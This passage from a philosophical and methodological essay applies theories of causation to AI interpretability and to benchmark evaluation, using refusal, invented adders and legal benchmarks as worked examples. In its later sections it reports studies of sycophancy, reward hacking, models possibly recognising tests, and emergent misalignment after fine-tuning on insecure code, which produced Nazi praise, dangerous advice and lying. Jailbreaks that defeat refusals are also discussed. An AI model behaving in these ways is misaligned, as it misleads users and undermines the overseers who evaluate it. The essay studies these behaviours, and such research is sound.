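Both equations for $R$ fit the measurements equally well, but they differ on what happens to $R$ when $D$ is changed. If $R = H + 3D + V$ describes the causes of refusal, then raising $D$ by 1 raises $R$ by 3. If $R = 7H + W$ describes them, then raising $D$ doesn't change $R$, and the two are correlated only because harmfulness and the unmeasured factor $U$ affect both. An engineer who hopes to reduce refusals by lowering $D$ needs to know which equation describes the causes, and measuring the three variables on more ordinary prompts won't help them find out.

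A single intervention can also miss a cause. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score for "Sorry" but also activates a later component that subtracts 2. Changing the head then leaves the score unchanged. In Woodward's terms, the head is a direct cause of the score but not a total cause, because its effects cancel. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, state the usual definition: $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ changes $Y$, or its probability, while all other variables stay fixed. Changing the head while holding the later component fixed would reveal the head's contribution.

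Geneticists face the same problem when they disable one group of genes and another takes over. They can keep the backup genes inactive while they vary the main ones. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the component plays no part, unless the researcher has ruled out backups.

Combining interventions also solves the puzzle of the mains and the standby generator. If we keep the generator off, as it actually was that evening, and cut the mains, the lamp goes out. Woodward grants that this strategy handles many, but not all, of the standard puzzles about individual causes.

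### Three kinds of causal question

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Association concerns what goes with what. Intervention concerns what would happen, in general, if someone changed something. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case that actually turned out otherwise. Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer questions on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, including refusals that a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round them) has defeated:

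| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can read refusal off this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the result holds for new jailbreaks |
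| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this jailbreak if its activations had been different? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

The barometer again shows why the top two rungs differ. Suppose that yesterday the reading was low and there was a storm, and we ask whether there would have been a storm if someone had held the needle at "high". The low reading shows that the pressure was low, and the storm shows that the other conditions for a storm were present. If we keep all that fixed and move only the needle, the storm still happens with probability 1, compared with 0.34 for an average day. Pearl calls the three steps abduction (working out the circumstances from what happened), action (changing the variable) and prediction (working out the result in those circumstances).

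Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching carries out only the action step, because researchers lack the causal model that the other two steps require. This seems too strict for the computation alone. A researcher who has the prompt, the weights and the random numbers can rerun the computation that produced a particular answer with one activation changed, and has no hidden circumstances left to infer.

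Editing an activation may not test a claim made in human terms, such as "if the model had taken this request to be harmful, it would have refused". It tests that claim only if the activation represents harmfulness and the edit leaves the model in a state it could have reached by recognising harm. Joshi and colleagues list when patching gives the correct counterfactual answer as an open question. Theories of causal abstraction are attempts to define when a high-level description matches a network's computation in the way such claims require.

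### Invariance

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), Woodward replaces Hempel's question of whether a generalisation is a law with the question of whether it is invariant. A generalisation is invariant if it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Such a generalisation can explain something even if it has exceptions or holds only for a limited time and place. This suits claims about language models, which often concern one version of one model and hold for most but not all prompts.

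The changes can be interventions on $X$ or changes in background conditions. The link between barometer readings and storms may hold in every season and on every coast, but it breaks when someone moves the needle. A regularity that holds widely when nobody interferes with its variables may therefore not be causal. A relation that survives interventions on $X$ in one setting but fails in another is causal but fragile.

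Invariance comes in degrees because a relation can hold under more changes or fewer, whereas on the traditional view a generalisation either is a law or isn't. To measure the effect of a change from $x'$ to $x$, we have to specify the background $B$ in which it occurs:

$$\text{effect} = Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

Suppose steering a model along a direction raises its refusal rate from 40 to 90 per cent on English prompts, but only from 40 to 45 per cent on Somali ones. A direction that added 50 percentage points in both languages would have a more invariant effect across these background conditions. Not all directions can be ranked this way, though. If one works in every language but only at low strength, and another works at any strength but only in English, neither effect is more invariant overall.

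### How organised parts produce behaviour

Even a highly invariant relation may not explain how the cause brings about its effect. In an influential 2000 paper, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argued that explanations in biology and neuroscience typically describe mechanisms, as did William Bechtel in his own work. Millière and Buckner follow this tradition, holding that a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they together produce the phenomenon.

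Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish etiological explanations, which give earlier causes of an event, from constitutive explanations, which describe the parts at work inside a system. We can explain the kidney's control of the salt balance in blood etiologically, by how kidneys evolved, or constitutively, by what the parts of a kidney do. In another of their examples, Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, helps explain the pop etiologically, because it shows how the gas's volume depends on its temperature. But the law only restates in symbols the fact that gases expand when heated, and explaining that fact requires describing the motion of molecules.

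A steering experiment resembles the gas law in this respect. It can show that raising the value along a direction increases refusals, and so help explain why an edited model turned down a harmless question, but it doesn't explain why that direction has this effect. A constitutive explanation would describe which attention heads carry information from the harmful words to the end of the prompt, how they raise the value along the direction, and which neurons in later layers turn that into a high score for "Sorry". Saying instead that the model is disposed to refuse is like saying that a sleeping pill works because of its "dormitive virtue". For Siegel and Craver, a constitutive explanation has to reveal something about the mechanism beyond the behaviour it is meant to explain, but it doesn't have to include every detail.

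In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that mechanistic knowledge helps to predict behaviour in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. No one had expected this from ordinary reliability tests. A method that highlights the important parts of an image would have picked out the label, but not explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. These neurons help explain why a written word can override a picture, and one would expect other labels to have the same effect. The example shows how mechanistic knowledge can reveal where a regularity will break down, though not that it always does.

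### Making a difference and producing an effect

"Cause" can mean something that makes a difference to an effect, or something that produces it, as one billiard ball moves another by striking it. Usually the same thing does both, but a gardener's failure to water a plant can make the difference between its living and dying even though nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. Wesley Salmon, in his later work, and Phil Dowe took causation to require a continuous process that carries energy or some other physical quantity, which excludes omissions. On Woodward's account, the failure to water is a cause because watering the plant would have saved it.

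The same thing can happen inside a model. Suppose a jailbreak works by keeping the value along the refusal direction at zero. A zero adds nothing to the residual stream for later layers to use, but the model would have refused if the value had been higher. An explanation of why a model answered five of 100 harmful requests will probably need to cite absences like this. Conversely, two attention heads may each add enough to the score for "Sorry" to make the model refuse. Both help produce the refusal, but removing either one alone would not stop it.

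Some mechanists, including Machamer and James Bogen, preferred to understand causation as production. They objected that difference-making relates inputs to outputs but leaves out how inputs become outputs. Woodward (2011), in *Mechanisms revisited*, replies that accounts of causation in terms of geometry and mechanical contact can't replace difference-making when we describe how mechanisms behave. He thinks that describing how difference-making relations are organised in space and time can capture some of the intuitions behind those accounts.

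Transformers support his side of the argument. Nearly every head and feedforward block adds something to the residual stream on every run, so a full record of what produced an answer would include nearly the whole model. To pick out the parts that matter for refusal, a researcher has to find out which changes would affect it. Siegel and Craver likewise treat the two accounts as complementary. Craver uses Woodward's theory to say which factors are causally relevant, and the mechanistic account to explain how they fit together. They consider the question of what makes a part relevant to the behaviour of the whole unsettled, since a system and its parts are not separate things that act on each other in the ordinary way.

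### Whether the definition is circular

Woodward's definition of causation is circular because it relies on interventions, which he defines in causal terms. An intervention must cause a change in $X$, must not cause $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, and must not share certain causes with $Y$. Woodward concedes that the circularity is even worse than critics had claimed. Menzies and Price had tried to avoid it by starting from people's direct experience of doing one thing and thereby bringing about another, but people can't use that experience to tell a real drug from a placebo.

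He replies that the circle isn't vicious, because the definition of an intervention relies on causal facts other than the one under investigation. To test whether a direction causes refusals, we need to know that the edit changes the value along the direction and has no other route to the output, but we don't need to know the answer already. If we couldn't learn something new from seeing refusals change under such an edit, experiments would be pointless. The account also isn't empty, because it conflicts with other accounts, for example over whether an omission can be a cause.

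The reply explains how people can use causal knowledge to gain more, but not how they could acquire any in the first place. It also gives up Hume's aim of defining causation in non-causal terms. If refusals change after an edit to a direction, either the direction is a cause of refusal or the edit reached the output by another route. In practice, the researcher has to rule out the second possibility on independent grounds. In a drug trial, those grounds come from earlier trials and from medicine. Researchers studying a network can get some of them from the program, by checking which numbers feed into which, but the program doesn't show whether the numbers that changed also carry information about something else.

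Critics have also asked what makes claims about interventions true. They argue that if a drug would help patients recover, this must be true because of some fact that is not itself about what would happen. In *Interventionism and the Missing Metaphysics* (2014), Woodward responds to philosophers who fault him for not identifying such facts. He accepts that biochemistry will normally explain why the drug would work, but he sees no guarantee that biochemistry, or the laws behind it, can be described without further claims about what would happen. In *Methodology, Ontology, and Interventionism* (2014), he presents his account as a contribution to methodology, not as theses about what causation ultimately is.

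If so, a follower of Hume can accept it. She can say that claims about interventions are true because of the laws of nature, and that the laws, as David Lewis held, are the axioms and theorems of the best summary of everything that happens. That summary covers the days on which someone moves a barometer needle, and on those days needle readings don't correlate with storms. Even if nobody ever touched a barometer, laws about air and metal would imply that moving the needle has no effect on the weather. But she can't read causes off the regularities in one set of observations, such as the barometer records or a model's answers to a benchmark.

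Method and metaphysics may not be fully separate. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues that probabilistic theories of causation cannot satisfactorily explain why scientists' techniques for inferring causes succeed. If he is right, their success is evidence about what causation is, and it counts against one family of theories close to Hume's. It would not refute every view on which causation depends on regularities, since a Humean can appeal to laws as well as probabilities.

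## Evidence from benchmark scores

A benchmark score is a frequency, the share of a particular set of items that a model answered correctly under one procedure for prompting and marking. A score of 90 per cent on an arithmetic test describes a regularity with exceptions, in which a correct answer followed nine out of ten sums. People usually want to conclude something broader, such as that the model can add.

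### Two models with the same score

Suppose the test has 100 sums of two-digit numbers, ten of which need carrying. An erratic model has a 10 per cent chance of getting any sum wrong, whether or not it needs carrying. It will get about 90 right, and let us say it gets exactly 90. Another model never carries. Given 27 + 35, it adds 7 and 5, writes down the 2, drops the 1 and answers 52 instead of 62. It also gets 90 right, because it fails only on the ten sums that need carrying.

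If a share $q$ of the sums on a test need carrying, the expected scores are

$$\text{erratic: } 0.9(1-q) + 0.9q = 0.9 \qquad \text{non-carrying: } 1(1-q) + 0q = 1-q$$

With $q = 0.1$, both models score 90 per cent. On a test where half the sums need carrying, the erratic model still scores 90 per cent, but the non-carrying model drops to 50. That proportion is closer to ordinary arithmetic, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits add up to ten or more.

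A longer test with the same mix of sums would not distinguish the models, but a list of their errors would. The non-carrying model's ten errors all fall on the ten sums that need carrying. Ten random errors would land on exactly those sums about once in 17 trillion tests. But someone has to think of sorting the errors by whether the sum needs carrying, and if no sums on the test needed carrying, the non-carrying model would score 100 per cent.

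This is Goodman's "grue" problem in another form, because "it adds" and "it adds without carrying" fit the same correct answers. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) applies the problem to legal benchmarks. A high score might reflect general legal reasoning, skill at answering questions about a supplied text, or recognition of patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions may predict the same answer to every test item but different results when a model is asked to find the current law and write a memo with citations. More items of the same kind may not help distinguish them.

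A score also leaves out much of what happened during the test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined transcripts from benchmarks that have become too easy to separate models by score. The transcripts still contained information about capability in their beginning, middle and end. In some domains, this information was in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages.

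### From the sample to further items

The most modest inference from a score is to new items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe it as a problem of statistical estimation. Let $f$ be a model, $x_i$ an item, $y_i$ its correct answer and $\ell$ the error on that item, here 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

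where $\hat{R}$ is the average error on the $n$ test items and $R$ is the expected error on a new item from the same source. Three conditions are together sufficient for $\hat{R}$ to be a good estimate of $R$. The items must be independent of the model, so that, for example, it did not train on them. They must be independent draws from one distribution. And there must be enough of them. With 100 items and a true error rate of 10 per cent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 100} = 0.03$, so any score from about 84 to 96 would be unremarkable.

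None of these conditions concerns how a model gets its answers. Both adders can meet all three, with an expected error of 0.1. That figure is correct for new sums with the same mix, but for the non-carrying model it becomes wrong when the mix changes.

Many published benchmarks give little assurance that even these conditions hold. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used any random sampling to choose items, while 12.3 per cent relied entirely on readily available datasets and 27.0 per cent did so in part. The paper gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers. AIME therefore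 has the same weakness as the invented test with too few carrying sums.

Only 16.0 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot tell a real difference from chance. 42.6 per cent reused material from existing benchmarks, which makes it more likely that the items were in models' training data. On GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models score significantly lower when the questions are replaced with similar new ones. Bean and colleagues think this is probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

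### Whether a test measures what it names

Even a perfect estimate of performance on further items doesn't show that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the reasoning, harmlessness or other phenomenon it names. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2 per cent of the benchmarks defined the phenomenon, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Of all the benchmarks, 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity. About a fifth required answers in a particular format, so a model that adds correctly could lose marks for its layout. These rates are approximate because two reviewers who independently coded 46 of the papers agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

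Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They contrast this causal definition with a tradition that focuses on correlation. The addition test partly meets their definition, because training the non-carrying model to carry would raise its score from 90 to 100. But removing the erratic model's slips would raise its score by the same amount, so a score of 90 doesn't show whether a model fails to carry or makes occasional slips.

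On the main alternative, the argument-based account, validity belongs to a conclusion drawn from a score, not to the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$: the measurements of a set of models $F$, together with further assumptions $A$, imply the inference $I$. To infer from a model's 90 per cent on the original test that it would also score 90 per cent on a test with more carrying, we have to assume that its errors don't depend on carrying, which is true of the erratic model but not of the other.

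Freiesleben and Zezulka see the two accounts as complementary, with the causal account defining validity and the argument-based account describing how to establish it. The example of the adders supports this view, because the argument for a score of 90 on the new test lacks a premise about what the errors depend on.

Using a score in practice usually requires several such arguments, and Reynolds points out that support for each step is not support for the whole chain. A benchmark may show that a model answers questions about supplied legal texts, and a law firm may show that its lawyers work well with a different tool on the firm's own cases, but neither result is a premise for the other. Companies selling legal research tools advertised that the tools' design made them free of hallucinations, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries.

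### Capabilities as common causes of scores

Psychologists often look for construct validity in correlations between tests. Two tests of mathematics should agree about who does well, and they should agree with each other more than with a history quiz. Latent-variable models explain such correlations by an ability that nobody observes directly. In the simplest case, with one capability $f$,

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

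where $x_i$ is a model's score on benchmark $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the link between the capability and that benchmark, and $e_i$ covers everything peculiar to the benchmark. If we put the scores and $f$ on a standard scale and the $e_i$ are independent of each other and of $f$, the correlation between two benchmarks is $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. Links of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. Read causally, the model makes the capability a common cause of the scores.

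Other common causes would produce the same correlation. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so mathematics and history scores will correlate even if nothing inside a model contributes to both. Shared training data could also be a cause. If two benchmarks take questions from the same websites, models trained on those websites will do well on both. Public leaderboards also list many closely related models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that Ilić and Gignac removed redundant models from a list of 3,862 and kept 591. They then found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and named it "Artificial General Ability".

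Kearns suspected that factors like this mostly reflect model size. He used results for 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size predicted. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but the rest could come from shared data or ancestry as well as from capabilities.

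His own proposal, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. In simplified form,

$$f = w \log n + u, \qquad x' = Lf + e$$

where $n$ is the number of weights in the language model, $f$ is now a list of several capabilities, $w$ gives the effect of size on each, $u$ is the part of each capability that size doesn't predict, and $L$ holds the links to the subtasks. The scores $x'$ are transformed to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped relation between capability and score. An ordinary latent-variable model of the untransformed scores had one dominant factor, with 72 per cent of the variation that the factors explained. In the structured model the three largest factors had 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

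Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size, but his results support this less well than he suggests. An analysis that used the transformed scores but left out size gave almost the same division (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so the transformation, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

He also tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time and estimating the capabilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80 per cent of scores on the hidden subtask to learn how it related to the capabilities, then predicted the top 20 per cent. The mean squared error was 1.156 on the transformed scale, against 3.561 for predictions from model size alone, so scores on other tasks seem to add information beyond model size. An earlier method, which summarises the scores without allowing for measurement error, had an error of 1.473. The structured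 model's advantage over that method was not statistically significant ($p = 0.637$), and about 70 per cent of the advantage came from a single subtask.

Accurate predictions would not make the capabilities causes, and Kearns says that he has no rigorous basis for a causal claim because his data are purely observational. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a latent variable estimated from differences between people can be a cause of those differences, but that it does not follow that the variable is a cause within any one person. Similarly, even if a "reasoning" factor caused one language model to outscore another, it might not correspond to any process inside either model.

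### Capabilities as dispositions

A capability can also be defined for one model at a time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it "a regularity in model behavior" over groups of items that share similar conditions. If we group the sums by whether they require carrying, the erratic model scores about 90 per cent in both groups, while the non-carrying model scores 100 per cent on sums without carrying and 0 on sums with it. This definition distinguishes these two models, provided the evaluator has chosen the right groups.

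But a model may be able to do something it rarely does, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. For example, a chat model that refuses to write malware may write it when someone rewords the request. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, therefore offer a conditional analysis, close to philosophical accounts of abilities as dispositions. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", under at least one set of background conditions, such as a style of prompt. A model "tries" to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. They don't assume that models have intentions.

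They suggest a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it isn't an attempt at addition. An evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and checks how often the rest are correct.

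The test gives an odd result for the erratic adder, which counts as able to add even though it gets one total in ten wrong. When the evaluator rewords a sum that the model got wrong through a random slip, the model usually gets it right. The answer should have stayed the same, so the evaluator discards the slip, and nearly all of the remaining answers are correct. This fits the idea that the slips are failures of performance and not of competence, but anyone using the model would still get the wrong totals.

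The non-carrying model gives 52 for 27 + 35. Its answer changes to 53 when 27 becomes 28 and stays at 52 when "plus" replaces the plus sign. It will pass the test on every sum if the evaluator changes only one number at a time. The evaluator can expose the error by replacing 29 + 31 with 20 + 30. The correct total changes from 60 to 50, but the model answers 50 both times.

Harding and Sharadin recognise that an evaluator who tests a model with altered questions has to find alterations for which the rival descriptions predict different answers. Their full definition depends on which explanation is best, and "adds without carrying" explains all of this model's answers better than "adds" does. On that reading, even the model's 90 correct answers are not attempts at addition in general, though the model could still count as able to add in a setting where no sum needs carrying. This verdict seems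 right, but the evaluator can reach it only by working out the model's procedure. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not be enough to determine which explanation is best, and they expect that researchers will sometimes have to intervene on a model's internal representations.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on multimodal models, builds intervention into the definition of a capability. It breaks a task into steps and measures how often a model succeeds on one step when the evaluator controls $E$, the results of the earlier steps that this one depends on:

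$$\text{capability under } a = P(\text{success} \mid do(E = a))$$

Here $a$ indicates whether the evaluator supplies correct results, false results or none. The evaluator could give the non-carrying model the digit to carry. If its totals were then right, the fault would lie in working out the carry rather than in using it, which a score alone can't show.

### Predicting one model from the others

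Evaluators can sometimes predict a model's results without any account of its capabilities. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways under different conditions. A test of sycophancy, for instance, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, with academic subjects as the conditions. The study covered nine evaluations and nine models, and three of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning.

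One predictor was the average of the other models' measured rates. Its correlation with the rates of the model being predicted averaged 0.53 across conditions. Models were much worse at predicting their own behaviour, with a correlation of 0.04 when they were given a description of the situation and 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions. The average of the other models did best on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored (0.89), and on a test of capability (0.83). On one test of models acting as agents, its correlation was −0.09.

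These predictions use no information about the workings of the target model, or even about its past behaviour. They succeed when the same conditions are difficult or tempting for most models, whether because of the questions themselves, shared training data or similar training methods. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the measurable variation is specific to a model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

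where $r$ is the correlation with the other models' average and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. The share was about 0.04 for capability, but it reached about 0.97 on the agentic tests of whether models follow a policy.

Predictions can also correlate highly with a model's actual failure rates and still get the overall level wrong. If other models fail on 10, 20 and 30 per cent of items in three subjects and a new model fails on 40, 50 and 60 per cent, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is 30 percentage points too low. The same method would miss the non-carrying adder if the other models in the pool could carry. Blandfort and Pawar also could not rule out that some models behaved well because they recognised a test. An evaluator could reasonably use other models' results to decide which academic subjects to examine first, but would have to test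 directly whether a new agent follows its instructions.

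## Evidence from changing prompts and training

Besides scoring a model's answers, an experimenter can change the prompt or the examples used to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of data) and see how the answers change. Neither change requires looking inside the model.

### Prompts as interventions

Medical researchers need random assignment to compare treatments fairly, but someone who compares a model's answers to two prompts doesn't. A person may have any reason for writing a prompt, but the reason can only affect the answer through the prompt itself. So for a complete prompt $x$,

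$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt} = x) = P(\text{answer} \mid do(\text{prompt} = x))$$

Records of ordinary conversations are as good as an experiment for the exact prompts they contain, but only if they include everything the model received. If an app adds hidden instructions for some users, comparing only what the users typed can mislead.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, extends this result to counterfactuals. Suppose a model received prompt $x$ and answered $y$, and we ask what it might have answered to a different prompt $x^*$. Beckers proves that we can find out by simply running the model on $x^*$:

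$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The proof relies on every token of the answer depending directly on the whole prompt. Changing the prompt changes the conditions under which the model produces each token, and the actual answer gives no information about what would happen under those other conditions. So for questions about whole prompts, all three rungs of Pearl's ladder give the same probabilities. Beckers warns that the rungs still differ in meaning, because recording what happened is different from claiming what might have happened.

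This proof treats the choice of each token as truly random, whereas real programs use pseudo-random numbers. Suppose a model refuses a blunt request half the time and a polite version of it half the time, and that it has just refused the blunt one. According to Beckers, the chance that it would have refused the polite one is 50 per cent. But if the pseudo-random numbers were kept the same, the answer would depend on how the program turns them into tokens. One method might make the model refuse both versions or neither, which would make the chance 100 per cent, while another might make it refuse exactly one, which would make the chance 0. The refusal rates are the same with both methods, so the choice of method doesn't affect most evaluations, which only measure rates.

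### From whole prompts to properties of prompts

People rarely care about the effect of one exact prompt. They want to know whether harmfulness causes refusals, and harmfulness is a property that many prompts share. The refusal rate for harmful prompts is an average over them:

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) = \sum_x P(x \mid \text{harmful})\, P(\text{refuse} \mid x)$$

$P(\text{refuse} \mid x)$ describes the model and can be read causally, while $P(x \mid \text{harmful})$ depends on which harmful prompts the test's author chose to write.

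Suppose a model refuses every bluntly worded prompt and no others. If 90 per cent of the harmful prompts in a test are blunt, and 10 per cent of the harmless ones are, the model's refusal rate will be 80 percentage points higher for harmful prompts. Yet harmfulness has no effect on whether this model refuses when bluntness is held fixed. The test confounds harmfulness with bluntness, even though the result for each prompt is unconfounded.

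A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. "How do I steal a car?" and "How do I steal a base?" share almost all their words, but the second is about baseball. A model that refuses because of the word "steal" will refuse both, while one that refuses because of harm should refuse only the first.

This pair also changes the topic, so it needs controls. Replacing "car" with "boat" changes what the user wants to steal but not whether the request is harmful. If the model refuses the car request but answers the boat request, the topic matters. Asking how to drive away in someone else's car without permission keeps the harm but removes the word "steal". These controls can exclude particular explanations, but any rewrite that changes the harm also changes something else. Using many pairs with different incidental changes reduces this problem.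 If the effect persists across all of them, it is unlikely to come from any one of those changes.

### Varying the questions in a benchmark

Researchers can use the same idea to test whether a model has learned a general method or only how to answer particular questions. GSM-Symbolic (2024), an early example, turned school mathematics problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines such variation with repeated attempts. It contains 136 families of four short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Questions within a family differ in names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image, but are meant to require the same skill.

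Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each question. The five best models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. The main measure of reliability was the probability that a model would answer each of the four questions correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best reached 92.4 per cent.

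Some drop is inevitable when one error in 16 counts as failure, so the size of the gap says little about the rule that a model follows. The two invented adders from the discussion of benchmark scores illustrate this. The erratic one gets any sum wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the other never carries. If each sum has a 10 per cent chance of needing carrying, their expected results are:

| Requirement | Erratic adder | Non-carrying adder |
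|---|---|---|
| Right on one try | 90% | 90% |
| Right on four tries at one sum | 66% | 90% |
| Right on four tries at each of four sums | 19% | 66% |

The adder with the wrong rule looks more reliable because it never makes a mistake on a sum without carrying. Repeating the same sum reveals random slips, but detecting a wrong rule requires variants that change something the rule leaves out, such as whether the sum needs carrying. If all four sums in each family needed carrying, or none did, the non-carrying adder would score 90 per cent on the last measure too.

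The real models showed both patterns. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. Kelly and colleagues argue that a lack of underlying capability rarely explains top models' failures. They point out that these models almost always get at least one of 16 answers in a family right. However, this is a weak test. The non-carrying adder would pass it 99.99 per cent of the time, since it fails only if all four sums need carrying.

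Their other argument is better. If a model lacked a skill, it should tend to fail all the questions that require it. But among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8 per cent of individual questions correctly on all four tries. If its failures were independent, it would do this for every question in a family $0.938^4 = 77.4$ per cent of the time. It actually did so for 80.5 per cent of families. This is good evidence against a missing skill if the four questions require the same one. That is open to some doubt, because different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same variant, which may have required something extra that its authors didn't notice.

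Changing how much a model reasons before it answers helps separate the causes of error. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score on mathematical and algorithmic questions from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but its score on visual questions only from 66.8 to 69.9. This suggests that many low-effort errors on the mathematical and algorithmic questions were slips in working through the steps. The visual errors probably have a different source, such as misreading the image. In about 8 per cent of wrong answers, models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

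Errors like these can suggest how a model works. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers looking for mechanisms should pay more attention to edge cases and patterns of breakdown, since different algorithms can produce different patterns of behaviour. But the rates in *Humanity's First Exam* aren't estimates for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. They also didn't test people for the same consistency, though single human attempts at the original question in each family were right 90.8 per cent of the time.

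### Triggering and structuring causes

Experiments with prompts don't show why a model responds to a prompt the way it does. The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which he returned to in *Triggering and Structuring Causes* (2010), helps here. When the temperature in a room falls and the thermostat turns on the heater, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat respond to a fall in temperature by turning on the heater, such as an electrician wiring it that way. With different wiring, the same fall might have opened the garage door.

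When a model refuses a request, the prompt is the triggering cause, and the training that gave the model its weights is a structuring cause. Researchers can study triggering causes by changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed, and structuring causes by fine-tuning copies of one model on different data and giving them all the same prompts. The copies start out identical, so any difference between them must come from the data or from chance in training. Training several copies on each dataset shows how much chance contributes.

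A dataset, like a prompt, has many properties. If a model changes after training on 6,000 examples of flawed code, the cause might be the flaws, the fact that the examples are code, or further training on one narrow task. Training experiments therefore need controls, as prompt experiments do.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which users asked for help with programming and the assistant gave them code with security flaws they hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The model then began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent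 when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

The original experiment had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users explicitly asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The first control shows that fine-tuning on code isn't enough to produce the effect. The second is more informative, because the model learned to write the same flawed code as the misaligned models. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's behaviour implies bad intentions, which it doesn't if the user wants the flaws.

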